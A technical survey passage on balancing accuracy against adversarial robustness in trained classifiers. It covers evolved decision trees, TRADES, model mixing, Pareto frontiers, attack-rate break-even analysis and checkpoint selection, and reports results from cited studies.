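The accuracy gap also varies widely outside image classification. It was zero for Calzavara and colleagues' two decision trees on the tabular Sensorless data. Their large-spread forest had a gap of −10 points on the REWEMA malware data, although this loss comes from restricting its thresholds. Each of these comparisons uses the same training data for both models, which is not guaranteed in most of Bunzel's comparisons.

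*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) studied adversarial training of language models on tasks such as detecting spam and classifying film reviews. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more total computing. These results cover only what training required, so they do not show whether robust models lose as much accuracy on text as on images. A direct comparison would be difficult because an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on changes to pixels has no obvious equivalent for changes to words.

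Wang and colleagues' ImageNet model comes closest to a vision-language result, because they trained it to match images with captions. But its 83.9% accuracy is for sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The loss of accuracy could be quite different for a model that describes images or answers questions about them.

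## Putting the weight into training

The balance between accuracy and robustness depends on what a developer sets the training program to maximise. In the simplest case this is a weighted sum,

score = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × stability,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0.1, one percentage point of accuracy is worth as much as nine points of stability. A program that searches through decision trees can use this score directly. Training a neural network with gradients requires smooth losses instead, because a tiny change in the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) usually changes no label and so leaves both accuracy and stability the same.

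### Evolving decision trees

Ranzato and Zanella (2021), in *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*, present Meta-Silvae, a program that evolves trees with this score. Their verifier, Silva, supplies the exact stability of every candidate under ℓ∞ changes. Meta-Silvae starts with a population of trees that have only one leaf each, and produces each new generation as follows:

1. Copy the tree with the highest score unchanged, so that the best score never falls.
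2. Draw two parents at random, each with a probability proportional to its score.
3. Replace a random branch of the first parent with a random branch of the second, and remove any part of the result that no input can reach.
4. With some probability, mutate the new tree by cutting off a branch or by turning a leaf into a new question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the new generation is complete.

If models A, B and C of the running example were trees in the population, their scores at w = 0.1 would be 0.84, 0.80 and 0.55. Their chances of being selected in each draw would be 38%, 37% and 25%, so even a poor tree often becomes a parent.

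When a mutation adds a question, Meta-Silvae compares candidate questions by the score of the whole tree. Ordinary tree-building uses only the training examples that reach the leaf being split, which is not enough for stability because a branch can be stable throughout a region while a question higher up sends part of that region down another branch.

Ranzato and Zanella tried eleven weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At w = 1 the program always returned a constant tree, the equivalent of model C. At w = 0.1, stability on the training data was already above 45% on every dataset and often above 60%. Such a small weight can have a large effect because many trees have nearly the same accuracy, so the stability term determines which one is chosen. On an artificial set of 100 points, an ordinary tree and a Meta-Silvae tree both labelled every point correctly, but the ordinary tree was stable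 on 87% of them and the Meta-Silvae tree on 94%.

The table compares Meta-Silvae at w = 0.1 with ordinary random forests. The budget is a share of each feature's range, and the other figures are percentages of the test set.

| Dataset | Budget | Forest: accuracy | Forest: stability | Meta-Silvae: accuracy | Meta-Silvae: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 33.3% | 100.0 | 10.2 | 100.0 | 89.1 |
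| Cod-RNA | 2.5% | 97.9 | 62.3 | 95.6 | 89.9 |
| Collision detection | 10% | 94.8 | 21.0 | 87.5 | 45.4 |
| Diabetes | 5% | 78.6 | 20.8 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10% | 86.4 | 0.0 | 86.4 | 46.9 |
| Ionosphere | 10% | 96.7 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 84.4 |
| MNIST | 11.8% | 94.9 | 0.0 | 95.6 | 81.7 |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 30.2% | 99.8 | 19.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 30.2% | 99.2 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 88.7 |
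| Sensorless | 1% | 99.9 | 22.2 | 94.7 | 57.4 |
| Wine | 10% | 94.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 | 68.0 |
| Average | | 94.7 | 19.8 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

For the full MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Meta-Silvae combined 50 trees. Everywhere else it used a single tree, with only four leaves for breast cancer.

The gain in stability is large, but the ordinary forest has the higher weighted score on collision detection (0.874, against 0.833 for Meta-Silvae), Sensorless and wine. A single tree may be too simple for these tasks, and a random search is not guaranteed to find the best one. Results also vary between runs. In 1,000 runs on the ionosphere data, half of the trees had a stability below about 65%, so the 84.4% in the table is a lucky result.

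Ranzato and Zanella also compared Meta-Silvae with two methods for training robust gradient-boosted trees, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Andriushchenko and Hein. Each cell shows accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein | Meta-Silvae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 99.3 / 86.9 | 99.3 / 93.4 | 100.0 / 89.1 |
| Cod-RNA | 89.8 / 75.8 | 93.1 / 78.7 | 95.6 / 88.3 |
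| Diabetes | 77.9 / 59.7 | 72.7 / 64.3 | 76.0 / 59.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.6 / 34.9 | 85.8 / 76.8 | 86.4 / 44.8 |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 99.7 / 97.1 | 99.8 / 98.7 | 97.9 / 93.1 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 99.5 / 93.1 | 99.3 / 96.2 | 98.1 / 88.1 |

Andriushchenko and Hein's trees have higher robust accuracy than Meta-Silvae's on every dataset except Cod-RNA. Meta-Silvae's trees are usually much smaller. For telling 1s from 5s, they have 30 leaves, compared with 3,258 for Andriushchenko and Hein's.

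*Coevolutionary Algorithm for Building Robust Decision Trees under Minimax Regret* (Żychowski, Perrault and Mańdziuk, 2023) compares Meta-Silvae with two later methods on 20 datasets. FPRDT chooses each question in a tree to minimise errors under attack, and CoEvoRDT, which the paper introduces, evolves trees and perturbations against each other. Both had even higher robust accuracy than Meta-Silvae on all 20 datasets. The comparison leaves out accuracy on unaltered inputs, which has nine tenths of the weight in Meta-Silvae's usual score. It also estimates robust accuracy from 100,000 random perturbations, which can miss the worst ones.

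### Other objectives for trees

Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, build the weight into each split of a decision tree. For every candidate threshold, their program GROOT finds the training examples that an attacker could push across it, and assumes that a share ρ of them move to wherever they do the most damage. If 20 examples are within reach and ρ is 0.25, five can move. At ρ = 0 the method ignores attacks. They interpret ρ as the share of attackers who try to evade the classifier. For example, only some malware authors will rewrite their code to avoid detection. However, their experiments all used ρ = 1, so they do not show how accuracy changes with ρ.

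Giving weight to stability in training can also serve purposes other than security, such as fairness. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, call a classifier fair to a person if it gives the same answer for everyone sufficiently similar to that person. This is stability with a different perturbation region. Using Meta-Silvae with such regions, they trained trees that were 35% to 45% fairer on average than ordinary ones, and accuracy fell by 3.6%.

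Żychowski and colleagues object to maximising robust accuracy because it can favour a constant tree when the perturbation budget is large. In their example, a perturbation can make three loan applicants look identical although one should be refused. No tree can then label more than two of them correctly, so a tree that accepts everyone counts as optimal. They propose minimising the maximum regret instead. For each perturbation of the data, a tree's regret is the accuracy of the best tree for that perturbation minus its own accuracy. In the example, the constant tree has a regret of 1/3 on the unaltered data, while a sensible tree has zero regret on all three versions of the data.

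### The TRADES penalty

For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues' TRADES replaces the two parts of robust error, ordinary mistakes and correct but unstable predictions, with two losses. It minimises the average over the training inputs of

loss(prediction on x, true label) + (1/λ) × max loss(prediction on x, prediction on x′),

where the maximum covers every x′ in the perturbation region of x. The second term is a penalty for predictions that change within the region and, like stability, it requires no labels.

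Each training step starts by adding slight random noise to the image, because the gradient of the penalty is zero at the image itself. TRADES then takes several PGD steps (ten in the CIFAR-10 experiments) to move the prediction as far as possible from the original one. Finally, it adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the sum of the two terms.

If the coefficient 1/λ is close to zero, the penalty has little effect and training mainly optimizes accuracy. In a toy example, Zhang and colleagues show that the solution approaches a constant classifier as the coefficient grows without limit, just as Meta-Silvae returns a constant tree at w = 1.

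They trained small networks with ten different coefficients and attacked the networks with PGD, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages.

| 1/λ | MNIST: accuracy | MNIST: robust accuracy | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41 | 91.09 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 99.38 | 92.18 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 0.4 | 99.35 | 93.21 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
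| 0.6 | 99.33 | 93.87 | 87.50 | 43.37 |
| 0.8 | 99.31 | 94.32 | 87.11 | 44.17 |
| 1 | 99.28 | 94.75 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 99.29 | 95.45 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 99.24 | 95.57 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 4 | 99.16 | 95.65 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 99.16 | 95.65 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy worsens as the coefficient grows. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 6.4 points of robust accuracy for each point of accuracy lost, while raising it from 4 to 5 gains only 0.3. On MNIST, accuracy hardly changes.

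With a larger network and a coefficient of 1, TRADES improved on standard adversarial training in both accuracy (88.64% versus 87.30%) and robust accuracy under the same type of attack (49.14% versus 47.04%). A TRADES entry also won a 2018 robustness competition against about 2,000 submissions.

### Objectives since TRADES

These robust accuracies are now far below the best, but the TRADES objective is still used. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes TRADES as a benchmark algorithm, and *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses it with a coefficient that rises during training, so that accuracy matters more at the start and robustness later. Raghunathan and colleagues combined TRADES with robust self-training. The resulting objective has one weight for the extra images relative to the labelled ones and another for the penalty.

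*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists several successors. MART reweights training examples that the network misclassifies, and other methods reweight individual inputs or reformulate the labels. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two recent methods, ReBAT and the paper's own RPAT++, on a small CIFAR-10 network. ReBAT reached 82.09% accuracy and 50.72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and RPAT++ reached 82.63% and 51.00%. Both differences are smaller than the sampling error, which is about one point for each figure. Using a larger perturbation budget late in training raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 4.5.

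### A trade-off curve for each architecture

One trained network shows only one balance. To compare whole architectures, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, minimise

ξ × adversarial loss + (1 − ξ) × ordinary loss

for several values of ξ. The adversarial loss is the highest loss in the perturbation region, averaged over the inputs. Each value of ξ produces a network with its own pair of losses, and joining these points gives the architecture's trade-off curve.

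Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, write the same family as ordinary loss + β × (adversarial loss − ordinary loss). Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, β = 1/2 weights both losses equally, and β = 1 gives adversarial training. Replacing the bracketed difference with a measure of how far the predicted probabilities move gives TRADES.

Deng and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with the weight ξ set to 0.001, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.999. They avoided 0 and 1 because several networks can share the lowest ordinary loss but differ in adversarial loss, and training with a weight of exactly 0 would not favor the one with the lowest adversarial loss.

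Deeper and wider networks were more accurate both on unaltered images and under attack. But their trade-off was also steeper, so they lost more accuracy under attack for a given improvement on unaltered images. Larger attack budgets made the trade-off steeper too. For very small budgets, Deng and colleagues derive that the rise in ordinary loss from choosing the most robust network grows with the square of the budget, if the loss is smooth and has a single well-defined minimum.

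They also found a more severe trade-off under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2, but their default budgets are not equivalent. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 allows changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.83 on a CIFAR-10 image, well above the ℓ2 budget of 0.3.

VGG-16, an older design, reached almost the same best robust accuracy as ResNet-50, although the two differ greatly in capacity. Deng and colleagues conclude that the type of network matters more than its size. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the two networks differ in both type and size.

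### What a weighted sum can miss

A Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other available model beats, where beating means being at least as good on both measures and better on one. Any model that maximises a weighted sum with two positive weights lies on this frontier. The reverse is not true, as three hypothetical models show:

| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Score, w = 0.1 | Score, w = 0.2 | Score, w = 0.3 | Score, w = 0.5 |
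|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.885 | 0.82 | 0.755 | 0.625 |
| E | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Here w is the weight on robust accuracy. E is on the frontier, since D is less robust and F is less accurate. But D scores higher than E at every weight below 0.4, and F scores higher than E at every weight above 1/6, so E never has the highest score. On a graph of accuracy against robust accuracy, points with equal scores lie on a straight line. Maximising the score moves this line outwards until it touches the last model, which cannot be one that lies below the segment joining two others.

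A developer might still need E, for example if the application requires an accuracy of at least 0.85 and a robust accuracy of at least 0.4. Maximising robust accuracy subject to a minimum accuracy of 0.85 would find it. Deng and colleagues first describe their curve with such a constraint, then replace it with the weighted sum. For linear models with the usual loss functions, the standard and adversarial losses are both convex in the parameters, so the frontier between them has no dents. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, and joining five points with straight lines would hide any dent between them.

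In the CIFAR-10 results for TRADES, the networks with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.8 are on the Pareto frontier of the ten networks, but neither has the highest weighted sum of accuracy and robust accuracy at any weight. They fall short by only about 0.7 and 0.2 points of robust accuracy, respectively, which could be chance.

Choosing randomly between two models can fill a dent in the trade-off curve. A system that uses D for a random third of its inputs and F for the rest has an accuracy of 0.85, the same as E, and a robust accuracy of 0.57, even if the attacker knows which model will answer. E is therefore worth using only if the application needs a single deterministic model.

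### Why a weight on losses is different

If TRADES used shares of inputs instead of losses, its coefficient c = 1/λ would have a simple meaning. The two parts add up to the robust error, so

error + c × (correct but unstable) = (1 − c) × error + c × robust error.

The coefficient c would equal w, the weight on robust accuracy, so at c = 1 only robust accuracy would count. Above 1, a stable mistake would incur a smaller penalty than a fragile correct answer. Yet Zhang and colleagues used c = 6 for their main CIFAR-10 network, which still labelled 84.92% of unaltered images correctly. In their table, the network trained with c = 5 has higher robust accuracy than the one trained with c = 1.

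A loss depends on the network's confidence as well as on its answers. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the true label. Suppose one network gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on nine inputs and 0.001 on a tenth. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its average loss is 0.70. Another network gives 0.7 on eight inputs, which it gets right, and 0.4 on two, which it gets wrong. Its accuracy is only 0.8, but its average loss is 0.47, so training on this loss would favor it over the more accurate network.

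Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that λ both sets the trade-off and compensates for the approximations introduced by replacing errors with losses. Equal weights on the losses may therefore not be right even for a developer who values accuracy and robust accuracy equally. Among the ten CIFAR-10 networks in the table, the one with a coefficient of 3 has the highest unweighted sum of the two accuracies, only 0.05 points ahead of the one with a coefficient of 2.

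### Setting the balance after training

Changing the coefficient normally means training a new network. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, instead combine an accurate ordinary network with a robust one, leaving both unchanged. For each class, the combined probability is

(1 − α) × ordinary network's probability + α × robust network's probability,

where α lies between 1/2 and 1. They first set the ordinary network's probability to 1 for its chosen class and 0 for all others. The robust network then overrules it only if its own favourite class leads the ordinary network's choice by more than (1 − α)/α. At α = 1/2 the required lead is 1, so the robust network can never overrule the other. At α = 0.6 it is 0.67, and at α = 1 the robust network always decides.

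This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right. When α = 0.6, if the robust network misclassifies an unaltered photograph of a lorry by scoring "car" 0.45 and "lorry" 0.35, its lead is too small to change the ordinary network's correct answer. If an attack makes the ordinary network answer "frog" but the robust network scores "lorry" 0.80 and "frog" 0.05, the combined prediction is "lorry". MixedNUTS strengthens the effect by transforming the robust network's scores to widen the gap between confident and unconfident predictions. It chooses the transformation's three parameters to maximise accuracy subject to a required level of robust accuracy, rather than to maximise a weighted sum of the two.

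On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues' MixedNUTS raised accuracy by 7.86 points over the best single robust model at the time, to 83.08%, and lost only 0.87 points of robust accuracy, which fell to 41.80%. Choosing at random between that robust model and the best ordinary CIFAR-100 model, which has an accuracy of 96.1%, could also reach 83.08% accuracy. But robust accuracy would then be only about 27% if the attacker knew which model would answer and could always fool the ordinary one.

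On at least one dataset, it is no longer beyond the accuracy-robustness frontier of single models. The table compares it with Wu and colleagues' CIFAR transformers and the billion-parameter ImageNet transformer, giving accuracy and then robust accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | MixedNUTS | Single transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.19 / 69.71 | 95.76 / 74.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.08 / 41.80 | 82.45 / 44.07 |
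| ImageNet | 81.48 / 58.50 | 83.9 / 71.0 |

The method could use these newer transformers as its robust component, so the table does not show that mixing has become useless. However, mixing has drawbacks. Every prediction requires two networks, and the ordinary network's all-or-nothing output gives an attacker no useful gradient, so Bai and colleagues had to design attacks that work around this.

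Another approach averages the parameters of two networks, so only one network has to run. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) fine-tunes a single robust network against different norms and combines the results as w × θ + (1 − w) × θ′, where θ and θ′ are the two sets of parameters. Changing w shifts the balance between robustness under one norm and under another, without further training.

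The common starting point matters because averaging the parameters of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. For example, a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v computes the same function with u = v = 1 as with u = v = −1, but averaging these parameters gives u = v = 0, and the network then returns zero for every input.

Generalist++ averages parameters during training. One network learns from unaltered images and another, with the same design, from adversarial ones. A third network keeps a running average of their parameters, weighted by a mixing ratio. After an initial period, the program regularly copies this average back into both networks so they do not drift too far apart. Wang and colleagues report a better balance between robustness and test accuracy than earlier training methods, without a larger final network.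 However, the method has to train two networks.

### Searching for several balances at once

Some recent methods don't use fixed weights. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses evolutionary search to find altered images rather than classifiers, and ranks 50 candidates in each round by Pareto front. The first front contains the candidates that no other candidate beats, the second contains those beaten only by candidates in the first, and so on. A program like Meta-Silvae could rank trees in the same way, and would then keep a model like E that no weighted sum would select.

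*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) adjusts the weight on each perturbation type during training. A type gets more weight if training on it also improves robustness to the others, and less if it reduces that robustness. The aim is to balance the types, since training against ℓ∞ changes, for instance, can slightly reduce robustness to blur or colour shifts, which can produce a dent in the frontier.

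*Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) goes further with MOSEL, a general method that learns a range of trade-offs using about as much compute as training one ordinary network. Its solutions are Pareto stationary, which means that no small adjustment of the parameters would improve every objective at once. This is weaker than being on the Pareto frontier, because a very different network might still be better on every objective. MOSEL lets a developer choose how to weight the objectives after training, but someone must still choose before the model is used, and the choice becomes harder with more objectives.

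## Choosing among trained models

A developer who already has several trained models can compute a weighted score directly from their test results, without the smooth losses that gradient training requires. In the running example, a weight of w on either stability or robust accuracy gives these scores:

| Model | Score with stability | Score with robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 − 0.6w | 0.9 − 0.6w |
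| B | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2w |
| C | 0.5 + 0.5w | 0.5 |

If the score uses stability, A scores highest when w is below 1/6, B when w is between 1/6 and 0.6, and the constant classifier C when w is above 0.6. If the score uses robust accuracy instead, A scores highest when w is below 0.25 and B when w is above 0.25, and C never scores highest.

The two columns differ by w times the share of inputs on which the model is wrong but stable. That share is 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C. At w = 0.7, C scores 0.85 with stability, and 0.35 of this comes from mistakes that no perturbation corrects. A small weight limits the problem. At w = 0.1, which Ranzato and Zanella used to evolve decision trees, A has the highest score in both columns. But a developer with a labelled test set has little reason to select models by stability, because the same labels are enough to compute robust accuracy.

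### The weight as a share of attacked inputs

With robust accuracy, the weight has a concrete meaning. Suppose that an attacker alters a random share w of the inputs and causes an error whenever the perturbation region contains an adversarial example. Then

expected accuracy = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × robust accuracy,

which is the weighted score. The score with stability has no such interpretation, because it treats a stable mistake on an attacked input as a success.

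This makes it possible to work out how common attacks must be before a robust model is the better choice. Suppose that one model is more accurate by *a* and the other has higher robust accuracy by *r*. The first gains *a* on the inputs that nobody attacks and loses *r* on the others, so the two are equally good when (1 − w) × a = w × r. Solving for w gives

break-even share = a / (a + r).

For A and B, the break-even share is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. In a real case, the best ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison has 91.0% accuracy, and the billion-parameter robust transformer has 83.9% accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy. If attacks on the ordinary model always succeed, the break-even share is 7.1/(7.1 + 71.0), or about 9%.

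A developer who is unsure of w needs to know only its average, because the score is linear in w. If w is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, its average is 0.3 and B is the better choice.

The formula assumes that the attacker never misses an adversarial example. If the attacker finds only half of them, perhaps because they cannot see the model's parameters, the effective weight is halved. An attack on 30% of the inputs then counts as an attack on 15%, and A is better than B.

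It also assumes that the attacker picks inputs at random. An attacker who knew which inputs were fragile would attack only those, and each attack would turn a correct answer into an error until no fragile inputs remained. A's accuracy would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 as w rose to 0.6, while B's would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 as w rose to 0.2 and stay there. The two accuracies would be equal at w = 0.3 instead of 0.25.

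### Unequal costs and attackers who respond

An error that an attacker causes may do more harm than an ordinary one. If an error on an attacked input does *k* times as much harm as one on any other input, the break-even share becomes a/(a + k × r). With k = 10, it falls from 25% to about 3% for A and B, and from 9% to about 1% for the ImageNet models. Estimating *k* can therefore matter as much as estimating the attack rate.

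The harm from an error and the likelihood of an attack can also differ between classes. Someone who writes malware wants the detector to classify it as harmless, but nobody has a reason to disguise a harmless file as malware. A developer choosing a detector should therefore compare the candidates on both accuracy on harmless files and robust accuracy on malicious ones. The usual robust accuracy is computed over both classes, so it also counts attacks on harmless files that nobody would carry out.

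The attack rate may depend on which model the developer chooses. Suppose that each attack costs the attacker 40% of what a success is worth, and that the attacker cannot tell in advance which inputs are fragile. An attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one 60% of the time against A but only 20% of the time against B, so attacking is profitable only against A. The attacker would therefore attack every input to A, reducing its accuracy to 0.3, and no inputs to B, whose accuracy would remain 0.8. A developer who measured the attack rate while B was in use would find no attacks and might wrongly conclude that A was the better model.

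### Perturbations that someone might notice

Robust accuracy is computed as if every perturbation within the budget were usable and every larger one harmless. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (Klemenc and Trittenbach, 2023) replaces this sharp limit with the probability that a perturbation goes undetected. It defines a model's risk as the probability of damage times the cost of that damage, which it assumes is constant.

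To estimate the probability, they run several attacks on each test input and keep the smallest perturbation that succeeds. If dᵢ is its size and Ψ(d) is the chance that a perturbation of size d goes undetected, then

probability of damage = (Ψ(d₁) + Ψ(d₂) + … + Ψ(dₙ)) / n,

where an input on which every attack fails contributes zero. If Ψ is 1 up to the budget and 0 beyond it, this is simply 1 minus robust accuracy. To estimate a more realistic Ψ, an operator could show people a small sample of altered inputs and fit a curve to the share that they miss. The same curve can then serve for every model in that application, provided that changes of equal size are equally noticeable whichever model they target.

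The choice of the curve Ψ can change which classifier has the lowest risk. Suppose Ψ falls in a straight line from 1 at perturbation size 0 to 0 at size 0.1. If we count ordinary mistakes as perturbations of size zero, the probability of damage in the running example is 0.43 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.50 for C, so B has the lowest risk. If Ψ instead reaches 0 at size 0.2, the probabilities are 0.57, 0.53 and 0.50, and C, the constant classifier, has the lowest risk.

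Klemenc and Trittenbach had no detector for their experiment, so they used the average robustness of the models as a stand-in, setting Ψ(d) to the share of all model and image pairs that need a perturbation larger than d. The table gives their results for four models on 200 CIFAR-10 images. The robust models come from earlier papers by the researchers named.

| Model | Probability of damage | Attack success at 2/255 | Attack success at 8/255 | Smallest perturbation for any image |
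|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00018 |
| Robust, Engstrom and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.00020 |
| Robust, Rice and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.00119 |
| Robust, Carmon and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.00095 |

They criticise the measure in the last column, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction on any image in the test set. It depends on a single image and shrinks towards zero for every model as the test set grows. It also ranks the wrong model first, since the model from Carmon and colleagues withstands attacks better at every size they tested. They object to fixed budgets because the two models in the middle swap ranks between 2/255 and 8/255. That evidence is weak, because the difference between 0.16 and 0.20 is only eight images.

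Each figure in the first column is the chance that a randomly chosen model and image need a larger perturbation than the model in question does on another random image, so it is not really a probability of damage. This chance must average about one half over all the models, however robust they are, and the four figures do average 0.49. If the ordinary model were left out and the figures recalculated, the other three would average about one half instead of 0.40. The method can therefore rank models without a detector, but a real detection curve is needed to judge whether the best of them is safe enough to use.

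### Scores that combine many measures

Developers often care about more than accuracy and robustness. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet models on nine measures:

- accuracy;
- robustness to attacks, to common corruptions such as JPEG compression, and to other kinds of image such as sketches;
- calibration error, which is the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy;
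- balance between classes;
- reliance on the object and not the background, and on shape and not texture;
- number of parameters.

These measures have very different scales, so a plain average would make little sense. The QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy) first converts each one into standard deviations from the average model:

QUBA = weighted average of (model's value − mean) / standard deviation.

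The sign is reversed for calibration error and number of parameters, because lower values are better. By default, each kind of robustness has a weight of 1/3, each of the two kinds of reliance has 1/2, and everything else has 1. The weights add up to 6, so robustness to attacks makes up 1/18 of the total weight.

Hesse and colleagues originally measured it with a single-step attack and a ten-step PGD attack, and divided accuracy under attack by ordinary accuracy. This ratio is the share of correct predictions that stay correct under attack, and it has the same weakness as stability. With exact attacks, the ratio would be 0.33 for A, 0.75 for B and 1 for the constant classifier.

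Replacing the two attacks with AutoAttack changed the overall ranking substantially, even though the rank correlation between the old and new robustness measures was 0.64. The original top five models had all learned partly from unlabelled images and had accuracies between 85% and 88%. With AutoAttack, the top five were all adversarially trained models with accuracies between 73% and 77%.

| | Original attacks | AutoAttack |
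|---|---|---|
| Mean robustness | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Average of 11 adversarially trained models | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| The same, in standard deviations above the mean | 2.9 | 21 |
| Average of 19 ordinary models with very long training | 0.47 | 0.05 |

AutoAttack defeats nearly all the ordinary models, so their results are close together and the standard deviation is tiny. A robust model is more than 20 standard deviations above the mean, so this measure adds more than 1 to its score even with a weight of 1/18. It contributes about 1.26 of the new leader's score of 1.45. The calculation also excludes the top and bottom 10% of models from the mean and standard deviation, which probably removes most of the robust ones and makes the standard deviation even smaller.

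Hesse and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack does not suit their benchmark well, and note that different weights would solve the problem. The last row of the table suggests that the problem is the standardisation, not AutoAttack. The original attacks make ordinary models with long training look almost as robust as adversarially trained ones, and AutoAttack shows that they are not. (The adversarially trained models score higher under AutoAttack. A stronger attack could not cause this at the same budget, so the two tests probably used different budgets.) Dividing by the standard deviation makes a point of robustness worth more when the models in the pool are similarly robust. Changing the attack raised the value of a point by a factor of 3.7, although users' needs had not changed. A weight based on the attack rate avoids this problem because it applies directly to the shares of inputs.

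### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers can also choose among checkpoints, the copies of the network saved regularly during a single training run. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, even as it keeps rising on the training images. They called this robust overfitting. The table compares the most robust checkpoint with the end of training under ℓ∞ attacks, in per cent. The last column applies the break-even formula to their results.

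| Training run | Accuracy: peak | Accuracy: end | Robust accuracy: peak | Robust accuracy: end | End is better if attacks affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 89.8 | 90.0 | 61.0 | 54.4 | under 3% of inputs |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 56.8 | 48.6 | under 6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.1 | 85.0 | 55.0 | 49.4 | under 14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.7 | 54.1 | 28.1 | 21.4 | under 17% |
| ImageNet | 63.0 | 49.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | never |

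In most of these runs, accuracy keeps improving slightly while robust accuracy falls, so a developer who selects by accuracy will pick a late, less robust checkpoint. The usual remedy is early stopping, in which the developer attacks a validation set of held-out labelled images after each pass through the training data and keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. Early stopping was as effective as several more elaborate methods. With it, plain adversarial training reached a robust error of 42.3% under the attack used in the TRADES paper, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES.

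Later work shows that the amount of training data largely determines how much early stopping matters. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack:

| Generated images | Checkpoint with best validation result | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
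| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |

With half a million images or more, the best checkpoint comes at the end of training, and training longer helps. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that robust overfitting was less pronounced at a training perturbation budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets.

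Some training methods may avoid robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one, BETA-AT, whose best and last checkpoints perform about equally well. Its best checkpoint is only about as good as those of older methods, so its advantage largely disappears when all the methods use early stopping. Early stopping is still useful with a faster optimiser. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), the Muon optimiser reached 40% to 44% robust accuracy within 10 to 15 passes through the data, well ahead of the standard method, but the last checkpoint could still be much worse than the best. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and averaging the network's parameters only partly relieve.

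### Attacks for the validation set

The validation attack has to be strong enough to reveal a loss of robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a more sudden failure in adversarial training with a single-step attack. Within 100 training steps, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while its robust accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%. Under a three-step attack, the collapsed network's robust accuracy was 86%. A developer who selected by accuracy or by robust accuracy under the three-step attack would therefore choose the collapsed network.

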